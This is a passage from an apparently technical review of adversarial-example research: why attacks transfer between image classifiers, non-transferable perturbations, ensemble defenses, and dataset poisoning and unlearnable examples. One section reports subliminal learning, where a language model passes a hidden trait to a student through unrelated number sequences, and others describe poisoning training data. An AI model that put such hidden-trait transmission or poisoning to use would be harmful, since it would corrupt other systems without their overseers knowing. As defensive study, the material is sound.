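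Nakkiran's four datasets make a cleaner comparison because all of them involve ResNet18s. True-label accuracy rose almost linearly with the target-label transfer rate. However, two of the four points nearly coincide, and the norm changes along with the transfer rate. A better experiment would gradually raise the weight on the ensemble term from zero, which would fill the gap between the PGD datasets and the non-transferable ones without changing anything else.

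### Learning methods that do not use labels

Step 1 treats the data as the only thing two classifiers share, but they usually also share a training method and often an architecture. Engstrom and colleagues say that some of the features behind adversarial examples may be learnable only by certain architectures, but the training method matters more than the architecture.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. Masked-image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to an image. Each method produces an encoder, a network that turns an image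 into a list of numbers. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on those numbers to test how well it could predict the image's class from them.

For training data, they used the related procedure that copies a model's response to a second image, along with that image's label, rather than the mislabelled fixed-shift images. The resulting dataset is called "non-robust" if the model is an ordinary one and "robust" if it is adversarially trained.

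Li and colleagues define the relative usefulness of such a dataset as the accuracy a method reaches with it, divided by the accuracy the same method reaches with natural images. Their overall score is the lowest value across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. If natural images gave 80% accuracy, 0.307 would correspond to about 25%, still above the 10% expected from guessing. The non-robust dataset scored even lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Its relative usefulness there was 0.645 for supervised training, but 0.141 for diffusion and 0.074 for contrastive learning.

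Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, rather like a backdoor, which is a meaningless mark planted in training images to trigger a chosen label. The comparison goes too far, because non-robust features help to classify unaltered photographs, while a planted mark has no connection with the classes in them. Li and colleagues have shown that the features fail a stricter test of usefulness than the one Ilyas and colleagues set.

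The test also has a problem, because part of the gap may come from how faint the patterns are, whatever their origin. In the non-robust dataset, the hidden pattern is limited to an L2 size of 0.5, and the visible picture is unrelated to the label. A method that never sees labels has little reason to encode a faint pattern rather than the picture, especially if it is trained to fill in missing patches. In the robust dataset, the changes have no size limit, and the visible picture matches the label.

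A further set of experiments partly answers this objection. Li and colleagues extracted patterns from the three label-free encoders, this time starting from random noise so that no visible object competed with them. They then trained all four methods on each dataset, with these CIFAR-10 accuracies:

| Patterns extracted from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
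| Contrastive encoder | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image encoder | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion encoder | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method did best with patterns from an encoder trained the same way. Contrastive learning can evidently pick up a faint pattern if it comes from another contrastive encoder. The evidence for masked-image modelling is much weaker, since it barely beat contrastive learning on patterns from a masked-image encoder.

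The transfer of attacks also depended more on training method than on architecture. Adversarial examples made with a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to two supervised networks with quite different designs, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3, but poorly to a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning. The separation between training methods is only partial. Adversarial examples made with the full contrastive loss lowered CIFAR-10 classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simpler attack, which just moved the encoder's output away from its value on the original image, lowered it to 33.2%.

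Although Li and colleagues wrote their paper as a challenge to the features account, it supports the link between transfer and learnability. Across learning methods, the attacks that failed to transfer came from models whose patterns other methods could hardly learn. Step 1 should be corrected to say that two classifiers share a response to patterns that learners of their kind pick up from the data. A different kind of learner may get little from the same images.

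### Superposition and shared interference

Some explanations of adversarial examples explain why they exist but not why they transfer. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident of a given class. The images they found varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If the region a network classifies as "cat" extends along nearly every dimension of image space, some part of it will probably lie close to any photograph of a dog. That would help explain why attacks on a single model, including Nakkiran's, almost always work. But two networks could have equally large "cat" regions that differ near a particular dog photograph, so we can't tell from the size of the regions whether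 one network's adversarial example will fool the other.

Superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons, offers an account of transfer as well. Let h be a layer's activity on an image, a list of m numbers with one for each neuron, and let vᵢ be the direction, of length 1, that represents feature i. The usual assumption is that h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of the feature in the image. A later layer reads feature j by taking the inner product of h with vⱼ:

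vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ).

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from the features that overlap with it. The interference does little harm on ordinary images because most of the aᵢ are zero.

An attack can make the interference much larger. Suppose the attacker can change each feature's strength by at most 0.1. Changing feature j directly adds 0.1 to its reading. If feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features, changing all of those by 0.1 in the direction that raises j's reading adds another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Most of the attack then consists of small changes to features unrelated to the target, which is how Gorton and Lewis explain why perturbations look like noise. They found some support for this in ResNet18, where they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split each layer's activity into separate features. In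 the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out what this means for transfer. Their toy network receives an amount of evidence for each of k classes, squeezes it into m numbers, with m smaller than k, and has to name the class with the most evidence. If wᵢ is the direction that represents class i, the best attack from class j to class t changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

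wᵢ·(wₜ − wⱼ).

Only inner products between class directions appear here. Rotating all the directions together changes each direction but not the inner products, so two networks can use their neurons quite differently and still be vulnerable to exactly the same attacks, as long as their inner products match.

The training data can determine the overlaps. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the evidence for each class varied independently. When classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% did. When all the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues believe that training moves features apart if they are often active together, because these would interfere most, and that stronger correlations leave fewer ways to arrange them.

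Independent researchers who repeated the toy experiments also saw transfer rise with correlation, although the rates differed in the paired and ring-shaped cases. But when the bottleneck layer was very narrow, features that were active together moved onto a shared direction instead of moving apart as the explanation predicts. Correlated data still pushed networks towards similar arrangements, which is consistent with the account of transfer, but avoiding interference can't be the only reason for those arrangements.

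The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. On CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues compared the class overlaps of networks trained from different random starts. The overlaps had a correlation of 0.99 when the last layer before the output had two dimensions and 0.80 when it had ten. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together every time. The account requires this consistency, but the transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98% all come from the toy task.

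If the account is right, step 1 leaves something out, because transfer also depends on how each network arranged the features it learned.

### Would these perturbations also teach?

Gorton and Lewis proposed that superposition also explains perturbation learning. They did not test this, but Stevinson and colleagues' toy network is simple enough that we can work out what should happen.

Take all the attacks towards class t, from every starting class, and average them. The average changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ·(wₜ − w̄), where w̄ is the average of all the class directions. Now build the simplest possible new classifier, one that multiplies an input x by the average perturbation for each class and picks the class with the largest total. The total for class t is

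Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢ·(wₜ − w̄).

The part with wₜ is the attacked network's own score for class t. The part with w̄ is the same for every class, so it does not affect which total is largest. The new classifier therefore gives the same answers as the attacked network, which is more than 95% accurate. (This ignores the rescaling of each attack to fit the budget, and it assumes that the network uses the same direction to write a class's evidence into the layer and to read it out, which was roughly true of the trained networks.)

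The result doesn't depend on how the network arranged its features, so it should hold even for independent classes, where attacks transferred only 5% of the time. Superposition therefore predicts perturbation learning whether or not attacks transfer. Step 4 should fail in this toy task because each perturbation contains a little real evidence for the target class, too weak to fool a network with a different arrangement but consistent enough for a learner to find by averaging. Neither group's main experiments include this test, which would be easy to run.

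This prediction is compatible with Nakkiran's results. The only thing that networks with unrelated arrangements share is that evidence for class t counts towards class t. Using an ensemble of them to prevent transfer would therefore remove the evidence for class t from the perturbation and leave only changes to other classes' evidence, which affect the attacked network through its particular overlaps. A classifier built from the averages of what remains would give an input the label of whichever class overlaps most with the correct one in the attacked network, and it would nearly always be wrong. So new classifiers should learn nothing useful from perturbations built to have no effect on other networks, but they might still learn a good deal from ordinary PGD perturbations that happen not to transfer.

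It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. The toy network is linear, so its perturbations reveal its weights almost directly. The calculation resembles Kumano and colleagues' theorems on learning from perturbations, which also depend on averaging over many examples.

### Subliminal learning

Two networks can also share their starting weights. Nakkiran ruled this out by giving every classifier a fresh start, but work on language models suggests that it could matter. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

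*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. The output never mentions cats, but a "student" model trained on it sometimes takes on the preference. This can affect the student's wording as well as its choice of favourite animal. One student replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their attempts to pass a trait between models with different starting weights failed.

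"Starting weights" here means the weights of the trained model that teacher and student both start from. A short calculation shows why sharing them helps. The teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, which produced the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the table of slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves along with it, whatever the input is about. This guarantee would not hold if the student began with different weights, because its slopes would differ from the teacher's.

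The theory suggested that a trait might pass only between models with shared weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this is too strong. They trained teachers to prefer a particular animal, had them write numbers, and trained students on the numbers. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models in which they could vary the initial random weights separately from the pretraining data. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, followed by those students' median gain in percentage points.

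| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97%, gain 35.3 | 86%, gain 9.6 |
| Random starting weights only | 47%, gain 6.0 | 37%, gain 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16%, gain 1.9 | 48%, gain 3.4 |
| Neither | 19%, gain 0.8 | 37%, gain 2.5 |

(For Pythia, "training data" refers to the order in which the models saw the same text. For OLMo it refers to the text itself.)

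Some of the trait gets through even when teacher and student share neither a trained model nor random starting weights, but the effect is far larger when they are the same trained model. Sharing only the starting weights recovers a small part of the difference in Pythia and none of it in OLMo. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they updated all of a Pythia model's weights, so it does not depend on low-rank adapters (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and that the earlier paper's title presents as the cause.

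But when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, instead of from the numbers the teacher produced, preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies of one model. Much of that signal was explicit, since the list includes the probability of the animal's name. Tang and colleagues tested this using only the teacher's ten most likely words at each position. When they removed animal names from the comparison, transfer between copies of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model dropped sharply but did not disappear. Almost no transfer remained between that model and a 410-million-parameter one. So both students could learn from part of the training signal, but the rest was useful almost only to a copy of the teacher.

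A model's ability to teach a preference also turned out to be separate from its ability to learn one. The 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Whether a signal can be learned thus depends on which model sends it and which receives it, and a failure in one direction is poor evidence about the other.

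The parallel with images is imperfect. A student that trains on numbers gets no "cat" label, so it must already connect the numbers with cats in some way. Every image in Nakkiran's dataset has its target label, so any learner could in principle find a pattern that goes with the label. Even so, subliminal learning is a reason to read step 4 narrowly. Nakkiran and Crawford et al. showed that classifiers trained from new random weights learn almost nothing about the target classes from non-transferable perturbations. A classifier that began from the attacked model's own starting weights might learn more, because it would share some of the accidents that the attack exploits. The calculation above does not settle this, because it covers small changes to the weights, and training from random weights changes them a great deal.

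## What non-transferability costs

To prevent both transfer and leakage, Nakkiran has to train ten extra classifiers and use all of them at every step of the attack. PGD needs one input gradient per step, while his loss needs eleven. Ten steps on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images therefore take 5.5 million gradients instead of 0.5 million.

Training the ensemble probably takes far more compute than the attack. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs, or 10 million forward and backward passes per network. Training ten networks this way would take 100 million passes, about 18 times as many as the attack. But the ensemble only has to be trained once, because it works for any number of images, target classes and budgets. Ten members may be more than the method needs, since Crawford and colleagues removed nearly all the learnable patterns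 with four.

Researchers have developed ways to build an ensemble with less computation, in order to make attacks transfer better. Wang, Ge and colleagues' 2026 benchmark describes one called LGV, which keeps training a single network at a high learning rate and saves several versions of it along the way. This improves transfer without training many independent models. It looks less suitable for blocking transfer, because the saved versions probably share many accidental features from training. If they came from the attacked model, the loss would penalise the same features that the attack needs to exploit. If they came from another network, their average would keep that network's accidental features, and the attack would waste part of its budget avoiding them.

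### Attack strength at smaller budgets

At Nakkiran's budgets, the attack succeeds about one percentage point less often than PGD, or slightly better than that. This may understate the cost, because both attacks succeed almost every time and there is little room for a difference to show. In the four-input toy model, cancelling the shared part reduces the attack's effect on the score from 57 to 40 per unit of budget. The success rates are then:

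| L2 budget | PGD | Shared part cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The non-transferable attack needs about 1.4 times the budget to do the same damage, but at a budget of 0.3 the difference hardly matters. The factor for a real network depends on how much of its gradient other networks share. If the networks' gradients are almost at right angles, as in Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks, removing the shared part would increase the required budget only slightly.

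Nakkiran reports only one budget for each norm, so his results don't show how a non-transferable attack's success depends on the budget. At small budgets, a sizeable share of PGD examples are bugs in Crawford and colleagues' sense, so a non-transferable attack should be able to succeed on at least those images. On the other images, it would have to find a perturbation that PGD did not, with very little room to search.

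Attacks can lose more strength than this, even with a large perturbation budget. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose budget was four times Nakkiran's, attacked a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Protecting a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 reduced the attack's success from 98.0% to 94.0%. They also attacked adversarially trained ImageNet networks while protecting ordinary networks of the same design, which reduced success on the VGG-16 from 97.3% to 73.0%. This drop might occur because an adversarially trained network does not respond to many of the patterns that could fool it without fooling other networks, but success on the DenseNet-121 did not fall (95.9% without protection and 96.3% with it).

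These figures also apply only to images that reach the classifier unaltered, since flips, crops and colour changes undid nearly all of Crawford and colleagues' non-transferable examples.

### What the ensemble has to cover

The ensemble can miss a useful pattern that only the attacked model has learned, like x₅ in the toy model, and a new classifier can then learn it from the images.

The ensemble therefore has to respond to the useful patterns that the attacked model has learned, but it doesn't have to resemble every classifier that might later train on the images. Networks with the same design and training data as the attacked model are the obvious candidates. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) supports this choice by proving that, for linear models, transfer depends directly on how similar the two models are. In its experiments with nearly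 equally accurate models, the one that did best on attacked data was less and less like the attacked model as the attack grew stronger, so the models most in need of protection are those most like the attacked model.

Adding models of other designs costs little if the attacker has them to hand. When Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and protected both a VGG-16 and a DenseNet-121, the attack fooled the protected networks only 1.1% and 1.6% of the time, and it still fooled the ResNet-50 98.4% of the time. Protection was again weaker when they had only relatives of the protected model. In an attack on a VGG-16, they used a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 to represent a ResNet-50:

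| Networks protected in the loss | ResNet-50 fooled, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 fooled, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 22.5% | 32.0% |
| Both | 12.7% | 28.5% |

Two relatives protected better than one on both datasets, but on ImageNet even two prevented only about a quarter of the transfer.

Neither Nakkiran nor Wang and colleagues varied the training data, which could matter more than architecture. Suppose the attacked model was pretrained on millions of web photographs and the ensemble was trained only on CIFAR-10. The attacked model might have learned useful patterns that no model in the ensemble had. The attack could then fool other models with similar pretraining, and a new classifier might learn from the images, even though the ensemble labeled them all correctly.

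### Slightly robust networks

A broader ensemble could include a network with a small amount of adversarial training. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted ImageNet examples by attacking ResNet-50s that differed only in the L2 budget of their adversarial training. They gave the examples an L∞ budget of 16/255 and tested them on ordinary networks of many designs, including a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The table shows how often some of these networks gave the target label.

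| Training budget of the attacked ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 39.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 68.9% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Springer and colleagues then tested whether the networks shared features as well as answers. They altered one photograph until the ResNet-50's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to a second photograph, then measured how similar a different network's last-hidden-layer responses to the two photographs were. For the vision transformer, the cosine similarity was 0.07 when the altered photographs came from an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.20 when they came from one with a training budget of 0.1. For the VGG-16, it rose from 0.33 to 0.53. They conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every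 network they tested, while ordinary networks overlap much less with one another. The increase is consistent, but 0.20 is still a modest similarity.

A very robust network may ignore many of the faint patterns that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks on it no longer change those patterns. A slightly robust network seems to keep the patterns that many networks use and drop more of those that few networks use.

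Even networks of the same design may differ more than Nakkiran's results suggest. In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), the same three researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images so that, as far as possible, only one ResNet-50's features predicted the label. Another ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of them correctly when the features came from an ordinary network, and 79.9% when they came from a slightly robust one. Part of the gap may arise because ordinary networks need only faint changes to the unrelated starting photograph, which leaves more of it visible. But the researchers also suggest, plausibly, that two networks may learn different features, because many small details can indicate "dog", such as the texture of the nose.

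A few slightly robust networks may not be able to replace a large, varied ensemble. They would probably be good at detecting the patterns that most networks share, but an ordinary ensemble should already detect those. The ensemble is most likely to miss a detail that only the attacked model has learned, and a slightly robust network may well miss it too. Slightly robust networks therefore look like a useful addition when the ensemble is small or its designs don't match the attacked model's, but a poor substitute for ordinary networks of that model's own design. They are also slower to train. Yang and colleagues needed 11.5 hours to train three small networks adversarially, compared with one hour for ordinary training.

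A transformer trained on Nakkiran's images is unlikely to learn anything from the perturbations, since even ordinary attacks on a ResNet-50 had little effect on ViT. The risk is higher if the attacked model is a transformer and the ensemble consists of ResNets, because the attack could then use any pattern that only transformers learn, and a new transformer could pick it up.

### A test set for one model

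If someone published Nakkiran's L∞ examples as a robustness test, a new ResNet18 would look almost immune, even though it had no defence and PGD aimed directly at it would almost certainly succeed.

A fixed set of adversarial images can test other models only if the images transfer. But a new classifier can learn about the target class from the same patterns that make them transfer. Testing more kinds of model probably requires images that carry more of this information. For example, a vision transformer looks safe against images made with an ordinary ResNet-50, so a fair test would use a slightly robust ResNet-50, whose images contain patterns that more kinds of network respond to.

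Withholding the target labels would not prevent the leak, because an existing classifier can supply many of them. In Nakkiran's experiments, a new ResNet18 predicted PGD's target label more than half the time. Keeping the test set small is a better precaution. Springer and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each tested on about 1,000 images, whereas the learning experiments on CIFAR-10 used 50,000. In Kumano and colleagues' theory, the interference from the original images is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so it would be about seven times stronger with 1,000 images than with 50,000.

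The conflict disappears if researchers share the attack instead of the images and run it on each model. AutoAttack works this way. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes it as a combination of white-box attacks, which use the model's weights, and black-box attacks, which do not. However, testers then need access to every model, which a fixed test set would not require.

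In some applications, the aim is to affect only one model. Wang and colleagues imagine a carmaker that wants to mislead a competitor's vehicles without affecting its own. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) uses the term "non-transferable examples" differently, for images recoded so that one authorised model can still use them while others perform near chance, even after retraining on labelled examples. Nakkiran's images instead fool only their chosen model.

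### Training models that do not share weaknesses

Instead of changing the images so that attacks don't transfer, one can change the models. The usual aim is an ensemble that averages its members' outputs, so that an attack has to fool several members at once. DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Train several networks in the ordinary way.
2. Take two unrelated photographs, x and xₛ. Alter xₛ within a small budget until a hidden layer of network j responds to it much as it does to x.
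3. Train every other network to give the altered image the label of xₛ, which is what it still shows.
4. Repeat with each network in the role of j.

Each network learns to ignore patterns that mislead the others. Yang and colleagues first considered subtracting a measure of the networks' diversity from the training loss, but that measure has no upper limit, so training might never converge. They used the loss for the correct label instead. Nakkiran's gradient-subtracting variant has the same problem, which his main loss avoids.

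In an ensemble of three networks, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for an earlier method called ADP. Results were less predictable for larger ensembles. In one ensemble of five, trained with a larger budget, 79% of the attacks on one network also fooled one of the others.

The next table shows the accuracy of ensembles of eight, with attacks at an L∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

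| Training | Ordinary images | Attacks made on other ensembles | Attacks on the ensemble itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

DVERGE loses little accuracy on unaltered images and protects well against attacks made on ordinarily trained networks. When the attacker also trained a DVERGE ensemble, accuracy under attack fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. Testing only on a fixed set of adversarial images made with ordinary networks would therefore have overstated how well DVERGE defends. Training a DVERGE ensemble of three small networks took 10.5 hours, nearly as long as adversarial training.

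Yang and colleagues did not test whether a new classifier can learn from attacks that fail to transfer within a DVERGE ensemble. The ensemble's networks can stay accurate by relying on different useful patterns, so an attack on one may fail on the others and still contain real features of the target class. A new classifier could then learn from it. If so, the other members of the ensemble would be a poor choice for Nakkiran's loss, because they have learned to ignore the features the attack should avoid.

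*TRS* (2021) put the defence on a firmer mathematical footing. It proves that, for small enough L2 budgets, the probability that a targeted attack fools both f and g is at most

(ξ_f + ξ_g) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ_f and ξ_g are the models' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either model gives the target label on an ordinary image. B is the steepest input gradient, S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, and β limits how quickly the gradients change as the image changes. Transfer becomes less likely as the denominator grows. When the gradients change from parallel (S = 1) to perpendicular (S = 0), the factor in brackets falls only from 2 to about 1.7. Different gradients are therefore not enough, so the TRS method also makes the models smoother by penalising steep gradients near each image. On CIFAR-10 with an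 L∞ budget of 0.01, its ensemble was 50.5% accurate under PGD, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE and 0% for a version trained only for different gradients.

*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) later found that limiting how fast networks' outputs can change as their inputs change made attacks transfer more between them. Both this result and the TRS bound can hold because the two papers measure transfer differently. TRS bounds the chance that an attack fools both models, while LOTOS counts only attacks that have already fooled the first. Smoother models are harder to fool, so the share of all attacks that fool both models can drop even as the share of successful attacks that transfer rises.

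The LOTOS method trains each network to respond weakly to the input directions that another network amplifies most. It works even if applied only to the first layer, so the networks can have different designs. Adding it to TRS raised accuracy under black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 from 30.8% to 41.5%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. Ordinary accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 73.3% to 67.2%.

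*Learning from Peers* (2025) describes newer methods for such ensembles, including LAFED, which makes the networks' internal representations less alike. But *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still calls adversarial training the de facto standard defence. In Yang and colleagues' results, adversarial training was far stronger than DVERGE when the attacker had full access to the ensemble, though it reduced accuracy on ordinary images much more.

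## Whether non-transferable perturbations can protect a dataset

Suppose an owner wants to publish a collection of correctly labelled photographs that people can look at but nobody can use to train a useful classifier. The owner can change each image once, within a small limit, before putting it online. After that, anyone can copy the images and train on them by any method. Researchers call images that defeat training unlearnable examples.

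A new classifier can't learn the target classes from Nakkiran's perturbations, but this owner has to stop it from using the visible objects. The perturbations leave those objects in place, and the labels now match them.

### Poisoning a dataset whose labels are correct

In an addendum to his paper, Nakkiran points out that the fixed-shift experiment already implies a way to ruin a correctly labelled training set. The argument relies on the fact that class names are arbitrary to a learner:

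1. In Ilyas and colleagues' dataset, a dog perturbed towards "frog", the next class, had the label "frog". The new classifier gave 43.7% of ordinary test images their correct labels.
2. Move every training label back by one class and leave the pixels alone. The perturbed dog now has the label "dog" again. Training runs as before, except that all the classifier's answers also move back by one.
3. An ordinary frog that the first classifier would have called "frog" now gets the answer "dog". A classifier trained on these correctly labelled images therefore gives the label of the preceding class 43.7% of the time.

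He expects that an attacker could force any other rearrangement of the labels in the same way.

The same renaming works for every fixed-shift result, including Nakkiran's own, so we can work out what would happen if the owner published his non-transferable examples with their correct labels. The accuracy originally measured against the shifted labels becomes the accuracy against the correct labels.

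| Perturbations, labels kept correct | Correct label | Preceding class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 0.5 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 16.2% | 43.7% |
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 40.4% | 23.7% |
| Non-transferable, L∞ 8/255 | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 27.3% | 33.2% |
| Non-transferable, L2 2.5 | 70.8% | 2.8% |

A ResNet18 trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images reaches about 95% accuracy. The non-transferable perturbations would lower that accuracy by roughly 20 to 25 points, and Nakkiran's PGD perturbations would lower it by roughly 55 to 70.

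Results are similar in the four-input toy model. With correct labels, a learner reaches 99% accuracy after training on clean data, 24% after training on PGD examples and 78% after training on non-transferable ones. The difference between the last two comes mainly from x₂, the useful but non-robust input, which only PGD reverses.

This way of protecting a dataset therefore needs perturbations that transfer, because the damage comes from real patterns of another class.

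### The same idea on ImageNet

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tested this kind of protection on a much larger scale. They ran an ordinary attack on one fixed network, a ResNet-18 trained on clean images, because searching directly for the perturbations that do the most harm to a network trained on them would mean training another network for every trial. The attack used 250 steps of PGD, with random image changes applied along the way so that the perturbations would survive similar changes in training. The untargeted version raised the loss for the correct label, while the class-targeted version pushed all images of a class towards the same wrong class.

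The table shows the accuracy of a new ResNet-18 on ordinary images after training on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

With a budget of 8/255, both attacks reduced the new network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing, while random noise only reduced it to 90.52%. On ImageNet the untargeted attack reduced accuracy much less, and Fowl and colleagues suspect that it pushed many images into a few classes. The added patterns would then carry little information about an image's label, and a network could ignore them.

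The new networks made the mistakes that Nakkiran's argument predicts. When the attack had pushed dogs towards "cat", the new network classified ordinary cats as dogs. It also classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly but only about 6% of the same images without the perturbations.

When Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the attacked network's answers, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. Wallace's distillation account could also explain such a rise, so they trained a new network on photographs of house numbers that the attacked network had labeled. That network reached 30.19% on CIFAR-10. A new network can evidently learn something from the attacked network's answers alone, but most of the gain depends on the perturbed images.

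A further test used the attacked network's labels but left every cat photograph out of the training set. The new network could still recognise ordinary cats, because the attack had altered photographs of another class so that the attacked network labelled them "cat". It failed on frogs, because the frog patterns had been in the removed cat photographs.

Poisons made with four other architectures reduced a new ResNet-18's accuracy to between 9.7% and 18.5%, so the owner doesn't need to know which network a trainer will use. Poisons made with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 were almost useless, and new networks trained on them still reached 81.79% accuracy. As in the fixed-shift experiment, the perturbations have to come from a network that uses non-robust features.

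The number of attack steps also mattered. With 50 steps instead of 250, the untargeted poison left accuracy at 16.53%, and a one-step attack left it at 76.35%. This may be why Nakkiran's ten-step PGD examples imply 40.4% accuracy while Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted ones gave 7.25% at the same budget. A longer non-transferable attack might do more damage than Nakkiran's figures suggest.

### Planting a shortcut

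An owner can also go the other way and make the images easier to classify. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add what they call error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss for the correct label. They look for network weights θ and perturbations δ that solve

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The procedure alternates between the two:

1. Train a network for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
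2. Hold the network fixed and run PGD on the noise, stepping down the loss for the correct label.
3. Repeat until the network classifies almost all the noisy images correctly.

The network must not train for too long between noise updates. Otherwise, it would presumably learn to recognize the real objects, and the noise would add nothing.

A new classifier trained on the published images can predict the labels from the noise, the kind of pattern machine-learning researchers call a shortcut. Once it does, its loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it what a dog looks like. Ordinary test images don't contain the noise, so the classifier has no basis for predicting their labels.

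Huang and colleagues made the noise in two forms, with a separate pattern for each image or one pattern for each class. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the per-image noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, and the per-class noise reduced it from 94.95% to 16.42%. They generated the noise with a ResNet-18, but it also worked on other architectures. A DenseNet-121's accuracy, for example, fell to 20.25% with per-image noise and 14.71% with per-class noise.

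A network can learn a shortcut that is not a feature of natural images. The clearest evidence is a simpler test in which Huang and colleagues gave each class its own pattern of random noise. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs would not have learned to connect that pattern with the class, so the noise should not transfer in the usual sense. Yet networks trained on the noisy images came to rely on the noise and did badly on ordinary photographs. Random noise protects a dataset poorly in practice, because a trainer could avoid most of the damage by stopping at about the fifteenth epoch, whereas error-minimising noise worked throughout training.

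The toy model shows why a shortcut can be so damaging. Suppose it has one more useless input, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and the owner moves this input by 0.3 towards each example's correct label. A model trained on ordinary data gives the input no weight, so the change does not affect its predictions. A new learner gives it a weight of 0.3/0.01² = 3,000, compared with 40 for x₂. On ordinary data the input is noise again, and the learner's accuracy is 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Photographs also hardly vary in many directions, including the checkerboard described earlier.

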